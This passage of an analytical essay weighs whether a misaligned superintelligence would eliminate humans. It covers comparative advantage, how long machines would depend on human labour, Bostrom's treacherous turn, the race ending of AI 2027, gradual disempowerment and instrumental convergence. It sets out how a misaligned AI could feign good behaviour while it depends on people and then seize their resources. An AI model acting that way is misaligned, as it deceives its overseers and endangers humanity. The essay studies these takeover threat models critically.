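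The gap could be much wider if machines used energy far more efficiently than people. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* imagines a person who needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one.

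The AI therefore saves 10 joules by trading and would get 10,000 by taking the person's energy. The post concludes that it would try to take everything even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That threshold seems too low on the post's own numbers, because an AI that tried and failed would presumably lose the trade. Comparing 10 joules with 10,000 gives a threshold of one in a thousand, which is still low.

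Rich countries usually don't invade their poorer trading partners, even though the same reasoning might suggest they would. The post gives several reasons for this. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by such a margin, and most of the value of a conquered country lies in its people and infrastructure, which a war would damage. Governments also dislike risk and have to persuade their own citizens. A superintelligence that could replace the people would have no need to preserve them for their economic value, so the peaceful behaviour of trading nations is rather weak evidence of what it would do.

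### Horses after the motor car

Horses are the standard example of workers who became too expensive to keep. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark's figures for Britain, where the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, a drop of at least 38 per cent. Our World in Data's figures since 1890 show a decline of about 40 per cent worldwide and 90 per cent in Europe. According to Clark, all the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding more.

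Horses were real workers who faced the bookkeeper's problem. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that their example doesn't show that comparative advantage fails, because horses never traded with anyone. Their owners decided what they did, and they couldn't opt out. The objection is correct as economics, but it makes the example more worrying, because people living under machines that had taken over might not be able to opt out either.

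Those who think people will avoid the horses' fate point out that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AIs and people have different strengths. Unlike horses, people can also learn to use new technology to become more productive. A farm worker who lost his job to a tractor could learn to drive one. These differences help to explain why machines have raised human wages so far. They would matter less with a superintelligence, which would also be better than the farm worker at deciding where to drive the tractor. The remaining difference is that people can own the machines.

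### Settlers and Native Americans

Yudkowsky's other historical example is the European settlement of America. He says Ricardo's reasoning doesn't show that Europeans could make themselves richer by trading peacefully and leaving Native Americans their land, because the land may have been worth more to the settlers than the labour of the people living on it.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that this slightly misstates what follows from Ricardo. Europeans could have grown richer through peaceful trade, since each side had things the other wanted, but they could have grown richer still by taking the land. Ricardo's model can't be used to choose between trading and taking the land, because it assumes that each side keeps what it has.

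The two sides traded a great deal. Colonists bought furs and deerskins, Massachusetts at times accepted Native American shell beads (wampum) as legal currency, and settlers paid for some large tracts of land, although they often imposed the terms or deceived the sellers. So the example can't support the claim that strong groups never trade with weak ones. Native Americans could be valuable partners to fur buyers, who needed hunters who knew the country, but an obstacle to farmers, who mainly needed the land.

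The comparison is limited because Native American peoples survive today, and courts, churches and political opponents at home sometimes objected to what the settlers did. The history is better evidence that profitable trade fails to protect land than that it fails to protect lives. But people who need land to grow food would probably die if they lost all of it.

### Why people don't trade with ants

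A common objection to the hope that humans could trade with machines is "We don't trade with ants". Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, asked why we don't. She listed jobs that ants could do better or more cheaply than people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, and estimated the cost of having them clean the floor of a small cafeteria.

A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs about $3, and Grace guessed that $5 a day might draw a colony away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip the carcass of a small animal. If they remove 1.5 kilograms in three weeks, they carry about 70 grams a day, and she thought the crumbs on the cafeteria floor would probably weigh less than that. A human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour for light cleaning, so the ants would sweep the floor each day for less than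 the cleaner charges for ten minutes.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants which floor to clean, and ants may be unable to remember an agreement for five minutes. If ants could understand an offer as simple as "leave the house and there will be honey in the garden", both species would gain. This also partly answers the LibraryThing reviewer, because a great ape can't negotiate a contract, however useful it might be. People can talk, make promises and understand fairly complicated offers, so Grace thinks the comparison with ants is misleading.

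She is right about the retort, but being able to talk doesn't guarantee a fair deal. Sheepdogs understand a good many commands, and farmers value their work. The farmer still decides what the dog eats and whether it breeds, and doesn't ask it to agree to the arrangement. Communication makes a weaker party more useful, and it makes giving them orders easier too. (The dog does at least survive, which is what matters here.)

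Ants can also do things that people can't, because nobody knows how to build an ant-sized robot that works as well as an ant. Grace concedes that machines may eventually have every skill that people have. They might then prefer to build something that does the job more cheaply than people, even if they can communicate with us well. But she points out that machines may become very powerful before they have all these skills, so people could keep some useful niches for a while even after a takeover.

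People could still offer to move out of a machine's way, a kind of trade that requires no skill machines lack. If a machine wanted a river valley, it might tell the inhabitants to move to a desert because that would be less trouble than killing them. But this would only delay the decision about whether to kill them, unless there is some land that the machine will never want enough to go to that trouble.

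### Owners, customers and scarce computers

Much of the economists' optimism is about a world in which humans remain in charge and don't need to earn all their income by working. Many people own land, houses or shares, and some own the machines. If machines multiplied and needed more land, rents would rise, and a landowner could live comfortably without doing useful work. People with nothing to sell except their labour would need help from taxes, charity or relatives.

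Ownership protects people only while somebody enforces it. After a takeover, the machines would decide whether a human's title to a field still counted. Whether they would have reasons to respect it depends on the law among the machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that much cleverer machines could ruin people without breaking any property rights. The machines could persuade people to make one bad trade after another, or sell them something addictive, until those people had almost nothing left.

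Human labour could also keep its value because some customers want a human to do the work. Chess programs beat every human player and cost far less, yet top players still earn a living because fans enjoy watching people play. The same could be true of sport, entertainment and companionship. *What Will Remain for People to Do* discusses what paid work could remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people, and these jobs are natural candidates.

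However, nearly all the customers for such work are human. If they lose their money and power, they can no longer pay for it, and people who sing only for other penniless people have nothing to offer the machines in exchange for food. A machine might like human singing, but then people would survive because of its final goals. Nothing in economics implies that a misaligned machine would have that taste.

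The argument from scarce computing power is different because it could apply even to a machine that had taken over and answered to nobody. A machine with a limited number of chips would have reason to use them for its most important goals. If people could run a water plant or repair a road, the machine might gain by leaving those jobs to them and keeping them fed. It wouldn't need human customers or have to respect anyone's property.

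But the machine would need to get more from people's work than it could from the resources they consume. That would depend on how easily it could turn those resources into more computers and robots. The machine could use energy from farmland to run chips only if it already had the chips, and making more requires factories, which take time to build. During that time, the Sylvanians' upkeep might be worth less than an hour of machine work, and trade would be Freedonia's best choice. Once the factories were producing cheaply, the same upkeep could be worth 20 hours, and the shortage of machines that had made the Sylvanians worth hiring would be over.

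## When humans would stop being useful

People currently do most of the work of building, supplying and repairing the factories that would make the Sylvanians redundant. How long a superintelligence would continue to need people depends partly on technology and partly on what counts as being useful.

### What "no longer useful" means

The phrase can describe at least three conditions.

People are *inferior* when machines do every task better and more cheaply. Premise 1 of the case for elimination is only that people would be inferior in this sense. Inferior people can still be worth trading with, as the hot dog example showed. Machines can even depend on them when there aren't enough machines in the right places to do the work. For example, four people are much worse than a crane at lifting a piano, but a town with no crane still needs people to lift one.

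People are *dispensable* when the machines could survive and multiply without them. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes testing this by imagining that every human suddenly dies. A population of AIs passes if it could keep copying itself indefinitely, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had. Intelligence alone isn't enough to pass, because an AI that knows how to run a power grid might still fail if people had never given it the robots to do so.

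People are *worthless* to a machine, as a means, when keeping them wouldn't improve its prospects in any future it has reason to plan for, including one in which an unforeseen event has destroyed its factories. Dispensable people might still be useful as trading partners or as a reserve, much as a house with mains electricity may have candles in a drawer. *B* in the earlier inequality falls to zero only when people are worthless, because only then does the machine have no instrumental reason to keep them.

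Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, grades dependence on humans more finely in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks how far an industry's output would fall if no human could work in it. In farming the answer has always been 100 per cent, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. Yields would also fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers lost their machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because a tractor and its driver produce far more together than either could alone. In Cotra's terms, an industry reaches adequacy when it could still produce something without humans, parity when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the humans, and supremacy when output would rise if the humans left. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner only makes a computer play worse.

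These grades show that humans could become dispensable well before they became worthless. Machines that had only just reached adequacy could survive without people, but if losing people cut their output by 90 per cent, the machines would have a very good reason to keep them. Even supremacy doesn't account for emergencies, when humans might still be useful, just as drivers carry a spare tyre although it makes the car slightly heavier on every journey.

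### What machines still need people for

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. They agree that this number is worth tracking. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of production and record which steps people do and which steps robots do.

The supply chain begins in mines, which produce the very pure quartz for silicon wafers and the metals for everything else. Lee argues that mining work is scattered. If a machine needs something from a mine in Chile and robots can do 99 per cent of the job, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the remaining 1 per cent. He says the same of climbing telephone poles and threading cables through crawl spaces. Building and repairing power plants and data centres presumably involves many jobs like these.

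People still maintain the machinery in chip plants, even though these plants look like the easiest part to automate because they already contain so much of it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* describes their reliance on maintenance that takes a lot of labour and experience. The trade association SEMI found that chip makers took more than eight years on average to adopt common standards for automated plants after recognising the need for them. It attributes the delay more to practical obstacles than to technical limits. For instance, engineers designed much of the equipment without robots in mind, and manufacturers organise their data in different ways. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, Samsung wants plants with no human workers by the end of the decade, but the sensing system it is developing for this mainly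 monitors production so far.

Lee also doubts that machines would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the equipment and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply seems stronger for chips, where demand is enormous, than for the thousands of mundane components further up the supply chain.

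The number of robots gives a rough idea of how much physical work machines could take over. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. Factories installed over 600,000 new ones that year, and manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 robots for professional services, most commonly for transport and logistics. At 9 per cent a year, the number of factory robots would take about 27 years to grow tenfold. Most of them are arms that do a set job in one place, and people load and repair them.

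Humanoid robots could in principle work anywhere a person can, but there are still very few. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the federation's count of 7,000 sold for industrial and professional service use in 2025. Many of these did no productive work, because the buyers wanted them for research or to generate AI training data. Carmakers were testing one or two at a time, or sometimes dozens.

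Sales have since risen quickly. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives one research firm's count of more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives another firm's count of about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The second firm classes more than 70 per cent of the robots it counted as industrial or commercial, but the first expects industry and services to overtake entertainment and research only over the next five years. So it is unclear how many of these robots do work that a machine civilisation would need. If sales tripled every year from about 60,000 in 2026, they would reach nearly 5 million a year by 2030, whereas the second firm expects half a million.

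Machines also need people's legal and political cooperation. People and their companies own the land, sign the contracts and grant the permits, and an alarmed government could have the machines' electricity cut off. No robot can replace this cooperation, but a takeover would make it unnecessary, since machines with effectively all the power would need nobody's permission. People who are useful only as owners or officials would then stop being useful all at once.

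Even if machines depended heavily on humans, that would protect only the people they needed. Forty million workers are about half a per cent of humanity. Those workers need farmers, doctors and families, so the number of people needed is larger, but it could still be far below eight billion. Cotra adds that once machines needed only a few thousand people, they might get by with a small group of volunteers or coerced workers.

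### Brains before bodies

Software is moving faster than robotics. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that AIs had already reached adequacy in AI research, meaning they could make some slow progress on their own. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. AIs would run the mines, power plants and chip factories after that, and she thinks this would by then mainly require building enough robots and putting AIs in charge of them.

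Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes a shortage of computing power, which might slow down AI research, from building times and regulations, which might slow down the automation of everything else. Somebody who expects both bottlenecks will predict gradual change over decades, while somebody who expects only the second will predict that superintelligence arrives quite soon, when people still do most of the physical work. The further automation lags behind AI research, the longer the superintelligence would depend on people.

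Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AIs will be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't useful yet. Cotra suspects that they mostly lack good brains, so better software could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades. A million-dollar prototype may run for only an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. Lee has also seen practical progress go slowly before, since small delivery robots still aren't everywhere six years after he wrote that they seemed about to be.

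Lee's examples are good evidence about how people do engineering, but weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would. Cotra also thinks such a machine might skip robots and develop something small and partly biological that copies itself. The robot counts would then be a poor guide to when people became dispensable. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably figure something out, but thinks it might take decades.

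They do agree that there could be an awkward stage in between. An AI could run everything while people with cameras and earpieces did as it told them. Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could replace the people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. At that stage the AI would be better than people at every kind of thinking but would still need tens of millions of them for physical work.

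### Why a dependent machine would behave well

A misaligned machine that needed people would have a strong reason to keep them alive and cooperative. Cotra points out that if AIs killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would be "taking themselves down with us". But its dependence would also give the machine a reason to work towards not needing them.

Suppose a machine values its future at 1,000,000 units and loses 100 units a year by keeping people. If it eliminated them today, there would be a 1 per cent chance of a breakdown that only people could have repaired, and it would then lose everything. The expected loss is 10,000 units, as much as it would lose by keeping people for a hundred years. If another year of preparation would lower the risk to 0.9 per cent, waiting would reduce the expected loss by 1,000 units, which is more than the 100 it would lose by keeping people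 for that year. It should keep waiting until an extra year would lower the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. The numbers are made up, but a machine that values a long future would wait to reduce even small risks.

A misaligned AI might cooperate with people while it is weak, because cooperation serves its goals, and stop once it is strong enough to achieve those goals without cooperating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". The AI's goals need not change at any point, and until the turn people would see a machine that did useful work, kept its promises and harmed nobody.

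A machine that depends on humans has reason to behave well even if it is misaligned, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is aligned. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a machine is misaligned. A machine with the goals its makers intended would certainly behave well for ten years, and a misaligned one that understood its dependence would have a 90 per cent chance of doing so. After ten years of good behaviour, the chance that the machine is misaligned has fallen only to about 18 per cent. Another ten years may add very little evidence, because a misaligned machine would still have the same reason to behave well.

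Good behaviour would be better evidence that a machine is aligned if misaligned machines were likely to reveal themselves. A misaligned machine that expected its makers to retrain or replace it might act before it was ready. If half of misaligned machines did something revealing within ten years, ten years of good behaviour would lower the chance that a machine is misaligned from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. The most informative test would be a situation in which the machine could betray people without risk to itself and knew it, but people might get to run that test only once.

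### The "race" ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings, and the "race" ending works through this logic year by year. (Alexander, the blogger Murphy was answering, rewrote the scenario in a livelier style.) In 2027, a fictional American company finds signs that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

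By December, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules and makes itself indispensable to officials. In 2028 it needs human workers to build its factories. Displaced workers move to special economic zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in Lee's story of the earpieces. By the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, but trade with the human economy makes it double faster.

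In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese rival agree to build a joint successor called Consensus-1, and people realise they are obsolete. A few niche industries still sell things to the robots, but everyone else pretends to work or lives on a luxurious basic income. Consensus-1 waits because its chance of success grows with its power, and people trust it more with each week that passes without incident. By early 2030 the robots have filled their zones and large parts of the ocean. They build around the areas where people live for about three months, until Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an impediment and kills them.

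People are already dispensable, or very nearly, for some months before they die. They are killed for the land they occupy, so even here uselessness isn't a sufficient reason. Consensus-1 also has its robots scan some of the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival. If that were possible, a machine could preserve most of the value people might have without keeping them alive.

The least convincing part is the speed of the physical build-up. A million robots a month is more than forty times the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in the whole first half of 2026. *AI 2027* compares the build-up to the conversion of car factories in the Second World War, but with superintelligences in charge, and notes that a car factory already makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. If Lee is right about repairs and hands, people would work in the zones for much longer,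 which would delay the ending but not remove the reason for it.

The AI Futures Project has revised the dates in AI 2027 more than once. In November 2025 it added a note explaining that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at publication, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In a 2026 update, it reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Because the milestone covers only software, it gives little indication of when machines could do without miners and electricians.

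### Willing servants and spare humans

Gregory Stock, a biophysicist, thinks a machine would have little reason to get rid of people. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book on AI, he imagines a rather dim AI wondering what to do with humanity. It decides to let people believe that it is serving them, while they build its power stations and chip factories, dig up its rare earths (too messy a job for robots) and put it in charge of their weapons. Stock jokes that people already do all of this and are "pretty cheap too". They work late, neglect their families and compete to spend trillions of dollars on AI.

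Stock is right that willing workers avoid most of the problems of forced labour, such as the need for guards. But his servants use few of a machine's resources partly because the human economy feeds them. After a takeover, their food would come out of resources that the machine could use for something else. The jobs he lists are also ones that machines can't yet do. His argument explains why a machine would want people now, which is consistent with *AI 2027*.

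Stock doesn't believe in doom, but he then supplies much of the counterargument himself. He asks what a machine would do if it tired of people, and answers that it could simply wait a hundred years. In that time people would go on serving it, train robots to do everything that humans do, and come to rely on it for food, heat, transport and company, until hardly any of them could manage without it. By then the machine could manage without people. Stock finds the motive for killing them baffling, but he gives no reason why waiting would hurt the machine, and people couldn't tell from a century of its faithful service what it meant to do next.

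Stock also mentions that people might be worth keeping as "insurance" against an unexpected crisis. This is the last use that people could have. If *r* is the yearly chance of a disaster that people could repair and the machines couldn't, and *V* is what the machines would lose, then a reserve of people is worth *rV* a year. If *r* is one in a million and *V* is a billion units, the reserve is worth 1,000 units a year. *V* would be enormous for a machine that aimed to spread through the galaxy, so even a very unlikely disaster could justify keeping some people alive.

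People might be good insurance because they are built differently from machines. A geomagnetic storm, which Cotra thinks a machine civilisation would have to guard against, could damage power grids without harming a farmer. A superintelligence could presumably design varied backup machines, just as *If Anyone Builds It* expects it to design varied advisers. But its blind spots may turn up in everything it designs, so a superintelligence that took unforeseen failures seriously would have some reason to keep humans as a backup it hadn't designed.

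Stock's century of comfort would make people useless as insurance. By his own account, they would end up with no seeds to plant and no knowledge of farming, so they would be helpless in the crisis they were meant to help with. A useful reserve would need people who could feed themselves and repair things without help, and such people would also be harder to control. The reserve could also be small, since a few thousand engineers and farmers in a remote valley might be as useful as eight billion people. Their value as insurance might therefore prevent extinction but give the machine no reason to spare anyone else.

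### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose their protection even if no machine ever plans a treacherous turn. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because neither can run without them. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted to be paid, and you have the money because somebody needed your work. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output in the United States, and people can spend that much mainly because they are paid to work.

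If AI did the work, most of the money people now earn from working would go elsewhere. Firms run by AI would outcompete those that kept people in charge. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or represented. People would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make them even less useful. If they tried to resist through politics, the companies gaining from AI could outspend them. Kulveit and colleagues note that cruel regimes in the past still depended on human workers, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A regime that ran on machines might survive without meeting those needs.

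In a milder version, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on dividends or a basic income, but lose their say over where the economy goes. In the worse version, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of the solar panels, people end up unable to afford land and energy. Each AI might be doing exactly what its owner asked, so making individual AIs obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

The argument may overstate how much decent treatment depends on usefulness. Norway's government gets much of its money from oil and still looks after its citizens, including those who will never work. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on Norwegians to staff its offices, hospitals and army.

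Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account is too mechanical. Its feedback loops only make things worse, he says, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would react to what they believed was coming, just as bank customers who hear a rumour can bring down a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their savings. Strikes, bans and political upheaval might arrive well before the machines could replace anyone. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

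This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the slide as inevitable. It is less damaging to the claim about incentives, because Kulveit and colleagues address why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They argue that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others. Jedlička shows that people would probably resist, but not that they would succeed.

Samsung offers a small example of how such a fight could go. Wccftech's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* presents the company's plan as a response to a costly dispute over bonuses. The workers organised, as Jedlička would expect, and had leverage because the chip plants needed them. If Wccftech is right about the motive, that leverage gave Samsung another reason to replace them. Workers in this position have to secure something lasting, such as ownership or a law that somebody will enforce, while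 they can still halt production.

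## What it would cost a machine to leave humans alone

A superintelligence that had no use for people could leave them alone, just as nobody bothers to destroy the rocks on the far side of the Moon, though they are useless to nearly everyone. It would have a reason to eliminate people only if it lost something by leaving them alone, as premise 2 of the case for elimination claims. If people were a danger to it, it might lose its safety. Even if they were harmless, it would lose whatever it could have done with the matter and energy they live on.

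### Why so many goals need energy

The thesis of instrumental convergence goes back to 2008 work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Bostrom developed it in 2012 and 2014. Bostrom lists means that serve many different goals, including staying alive, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, inventing better technology and acquiring resources. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. There is always another digit, so the machine can always use another computer and the power to run it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes Bostrom's conclusion that such a machine would often have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources", and that human beings are physical resources too.

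Human bodies wouldn't be worth much as raw material. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, most of it water, and would fit into less than half a cubic kilometre. A machine could get far more material from a mountain. The farmland, fresh water, cool atmosphere and sunlight that keep people alive would be worth more to it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple mathematical reason why extra resources are useful. Let Π₁ be all the plans a machine could carry out with what it has, and Π₂ all the plans it could carry out with more, including every plan in Π₁. If *V* measures how well the machine expects a plan to serve its goals, then

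best *V* in Π₂ ≥ best *V* in Π₁,

because the machine can always ignore the new plans. This holds only if the extra resources are free. A free piano does no harm to somebody who can't play, unless it fills the living room. Real resources take time and effort to collect, and taking them from others may start a fight.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that an AI would acquire resources in the cheapest way, which might be to mine an empty desert. So instrumental convergence implies that a machine with an open-ended goal would have a use for the resources people live on, but it doesn't establish whether or when taking them would be worth the trouble.

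### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky tried to estimate what superintelligent machines would give up by sparing Earth. He was answering effective accelerationists, who want faster AI development and often say the solar system is so big that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. He imagined machines surrounding the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its light, a structure called a Dyson sphere. To keep the people on Earth alive, the machines would have to leave a gap that lets sunlight through to the planet.

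From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius. By the time sunlight gets this far, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*D*², where *D* is the distance from the Sun. Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*D*² = *R*² / 4*D*².

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *D* at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than one part in two billion. Yudkowsky compares asking for this fraction to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse.

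The $77 buys only the light that falls on Earth at any one moment, and Earth moves. If the machines left a permanent opening all the way along its orbit, the gap would be a ring 2*R* wide and 2π*D* long. Its share of the sphere would be

(2*R* × 2π*D*) / 4π*D*² = *R* / *D*,

or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is some 94,000 times as much, and Arnault would now have to give up $7.3 million. The machines could save most of that by turning each collector aside as Earth passed behind it, but then they would have to pay for the steering. Both figures also treat the Sun as a point. The real Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth, so collectors at the edge of a narrow gap would hide part of it, and the gap would have to be wider unless the collectors were further out than Earth.

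But people need very little of the light that Earth receives. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts. A machine that found a more efficient way to make food than growing crops could keep everyone alive on a minute fraction of the sunlight that Arnault's $77 represents.

| What the machine gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
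|---|---|---|
| The energy that human bodies run on | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | $0.0004 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A permanent gap along Earth's orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.3 million |

Yudkowsky argues that a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want. Arnault could easily afford a $77 cookie, but being rich doesn't make him want one. Even if he spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could do. In the earlier inequality, if *B*, *W* and *K* are all exactly zero, any *U* above zero gives the machine a reason to eliminate humanity.

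Arnault would be giving his money away, whereas the machines would be taking something people already have. Many people who would never send a stranger $77 wouldn't steal $77 from one either, even if they were sure to get away with it. Conscience or respect for the law stops them, and the case for elimination assumes that the machines have neither. The comparison therefore works under those assumptions, but it gives no reason to believe them.

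By the same arithmetic, a machine might spare people even if it cared about them very little. Suppose it gave human survival a billionth of the weight it gave everything else. On Arnault's scale, it would pay up to $170 to keep people alive, which covers the $77 and leaves $93 for steering the collectors. It wouldn't pay $7.3 million for the permanent gap. So whether such a machine spared people could depend on whether the collectors could be steered for $93 or less.

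### Death as a by-product

Deliberately killing people takes some effort, which counts towards *K*. Building a Dyson sphere without a gap takes no more effort than building one with a gap, and may take less. A machine that gave people no weight would build whichever sphere worked best, and Earth would freeze.

Heat could kill people much earlier. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and human industry uses about 18 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If machines ran enormous numbers of fusion reactors, or beamed power down from orbit, Earth would have to radiate that heat away too. Extra heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C, and 10 per cent would warm it by roughly 7°C. If machine industry started at today's human energy use and doubled every year, about as fast as the robot economy in *AI 2027*, its heat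 would reach 1 per cent in about six years and 10 per cent in less than ten. Before the end of the thirteenth year it would match the heat Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the planet would be more than 50°C hotter.

A superintelligence would not have to want people dead to cause their deaths, but it would certainly foresee them. Engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir likewise have nothing against the ants there, but know the ants will drown. Because the machine would know that people would die, even a slight concern for them could make it choose another site or source of power, provided the alternative took few extra resources. It might also choose an alternative for its own sake, since computers have to stay cool.

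Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned this reasoning into theorems in 2015. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) explains their model, which divides the universe into regions. The machine assigns a value to each state a region could be in and tries to maximize the total across regions. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns at least as many resources as the machine puts in. If the machine is indifferent to a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the proceeds would let it do better elsewhere, all its best plans involve taking resources from the region. And if the values it assigns to the region's best and worst states differ by at most *c*, it will still take the region's resources whenever doing so lets it gain more than *c* elsewhere.

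The number *c* plays the same role as *W* in the inequality, so both sides of the comparison matter in the theorems too. Even a large *c* might not help people much, because they need the machine to care about them, and it could care a great deal about the place where they live without caring about them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, a universe made of bits, a machine that values the human region highly still rearranges it to suit its own idea of a good region.

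Thorstad finds the results plausible but unsurprising. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He also asks why a machine's designers would give the human region a low weight when they could give it a high one. That is a good question about premise 4, but it doesn't affect premise 2, because a machine with no concern for people would still take whatever brought it a net benefit.

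Simple AI systems have already done this kind of damage to virtual trees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions an agent that researchers trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful. The agent learned to chop as quickly as possible and, without any hostility to forests, caused deforestation in new surroundings.

The example shows that an AI can ruin something just by being good at an ordinary task, but it shows very little about superintelligence. A superintelligence would foresee the effects of its chopping, and if it wanted a steady supply of wood, it would leave enough trees for the forest to grow back.

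### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence supports conclusions as strong as Bostrom's. Gallow points out that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he probably won't try to earn it, because he would rather have the time it would take. He also argues that anyone who says a superintelligence could get everything easily, with few drawbacks, is already making a claim about its desires, because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want.

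He then works out what would follow if a machine's desires really were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each way the world could turn out a random value, independent of the others. Sia would then be as likely to prefer one of two options as the other, so she would be as likely to prefer leaving people alone as eliminating them.

Gallow does find three biases when there are more options or several choices in a row. Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to act in ways that give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that she will pass up the first. But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. He also doubts that a preference for more choices would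 lead her to eliminate people, since a world without other agents might give her fewer decisions to make.

Gallow's result is a good answer to anyone who thinks that purely random desires would lead to elimination, but it is less reassuring about machines that companies actually train. Giving each possible world its own random value makes it very unlikely that Sia will want more of any particular kind of thing, such as digits of pi, proofs or profits. A machine trained to produce proofs might well end up wanting more proofs, or something correlated with them, and more energy could then help it get what it wants. Gallow mentions that training might make some desires more likely than others, but sets this possibility aside. He thinks people need to do careful empirical work on what future AI systems will want, and his opponents could agree.

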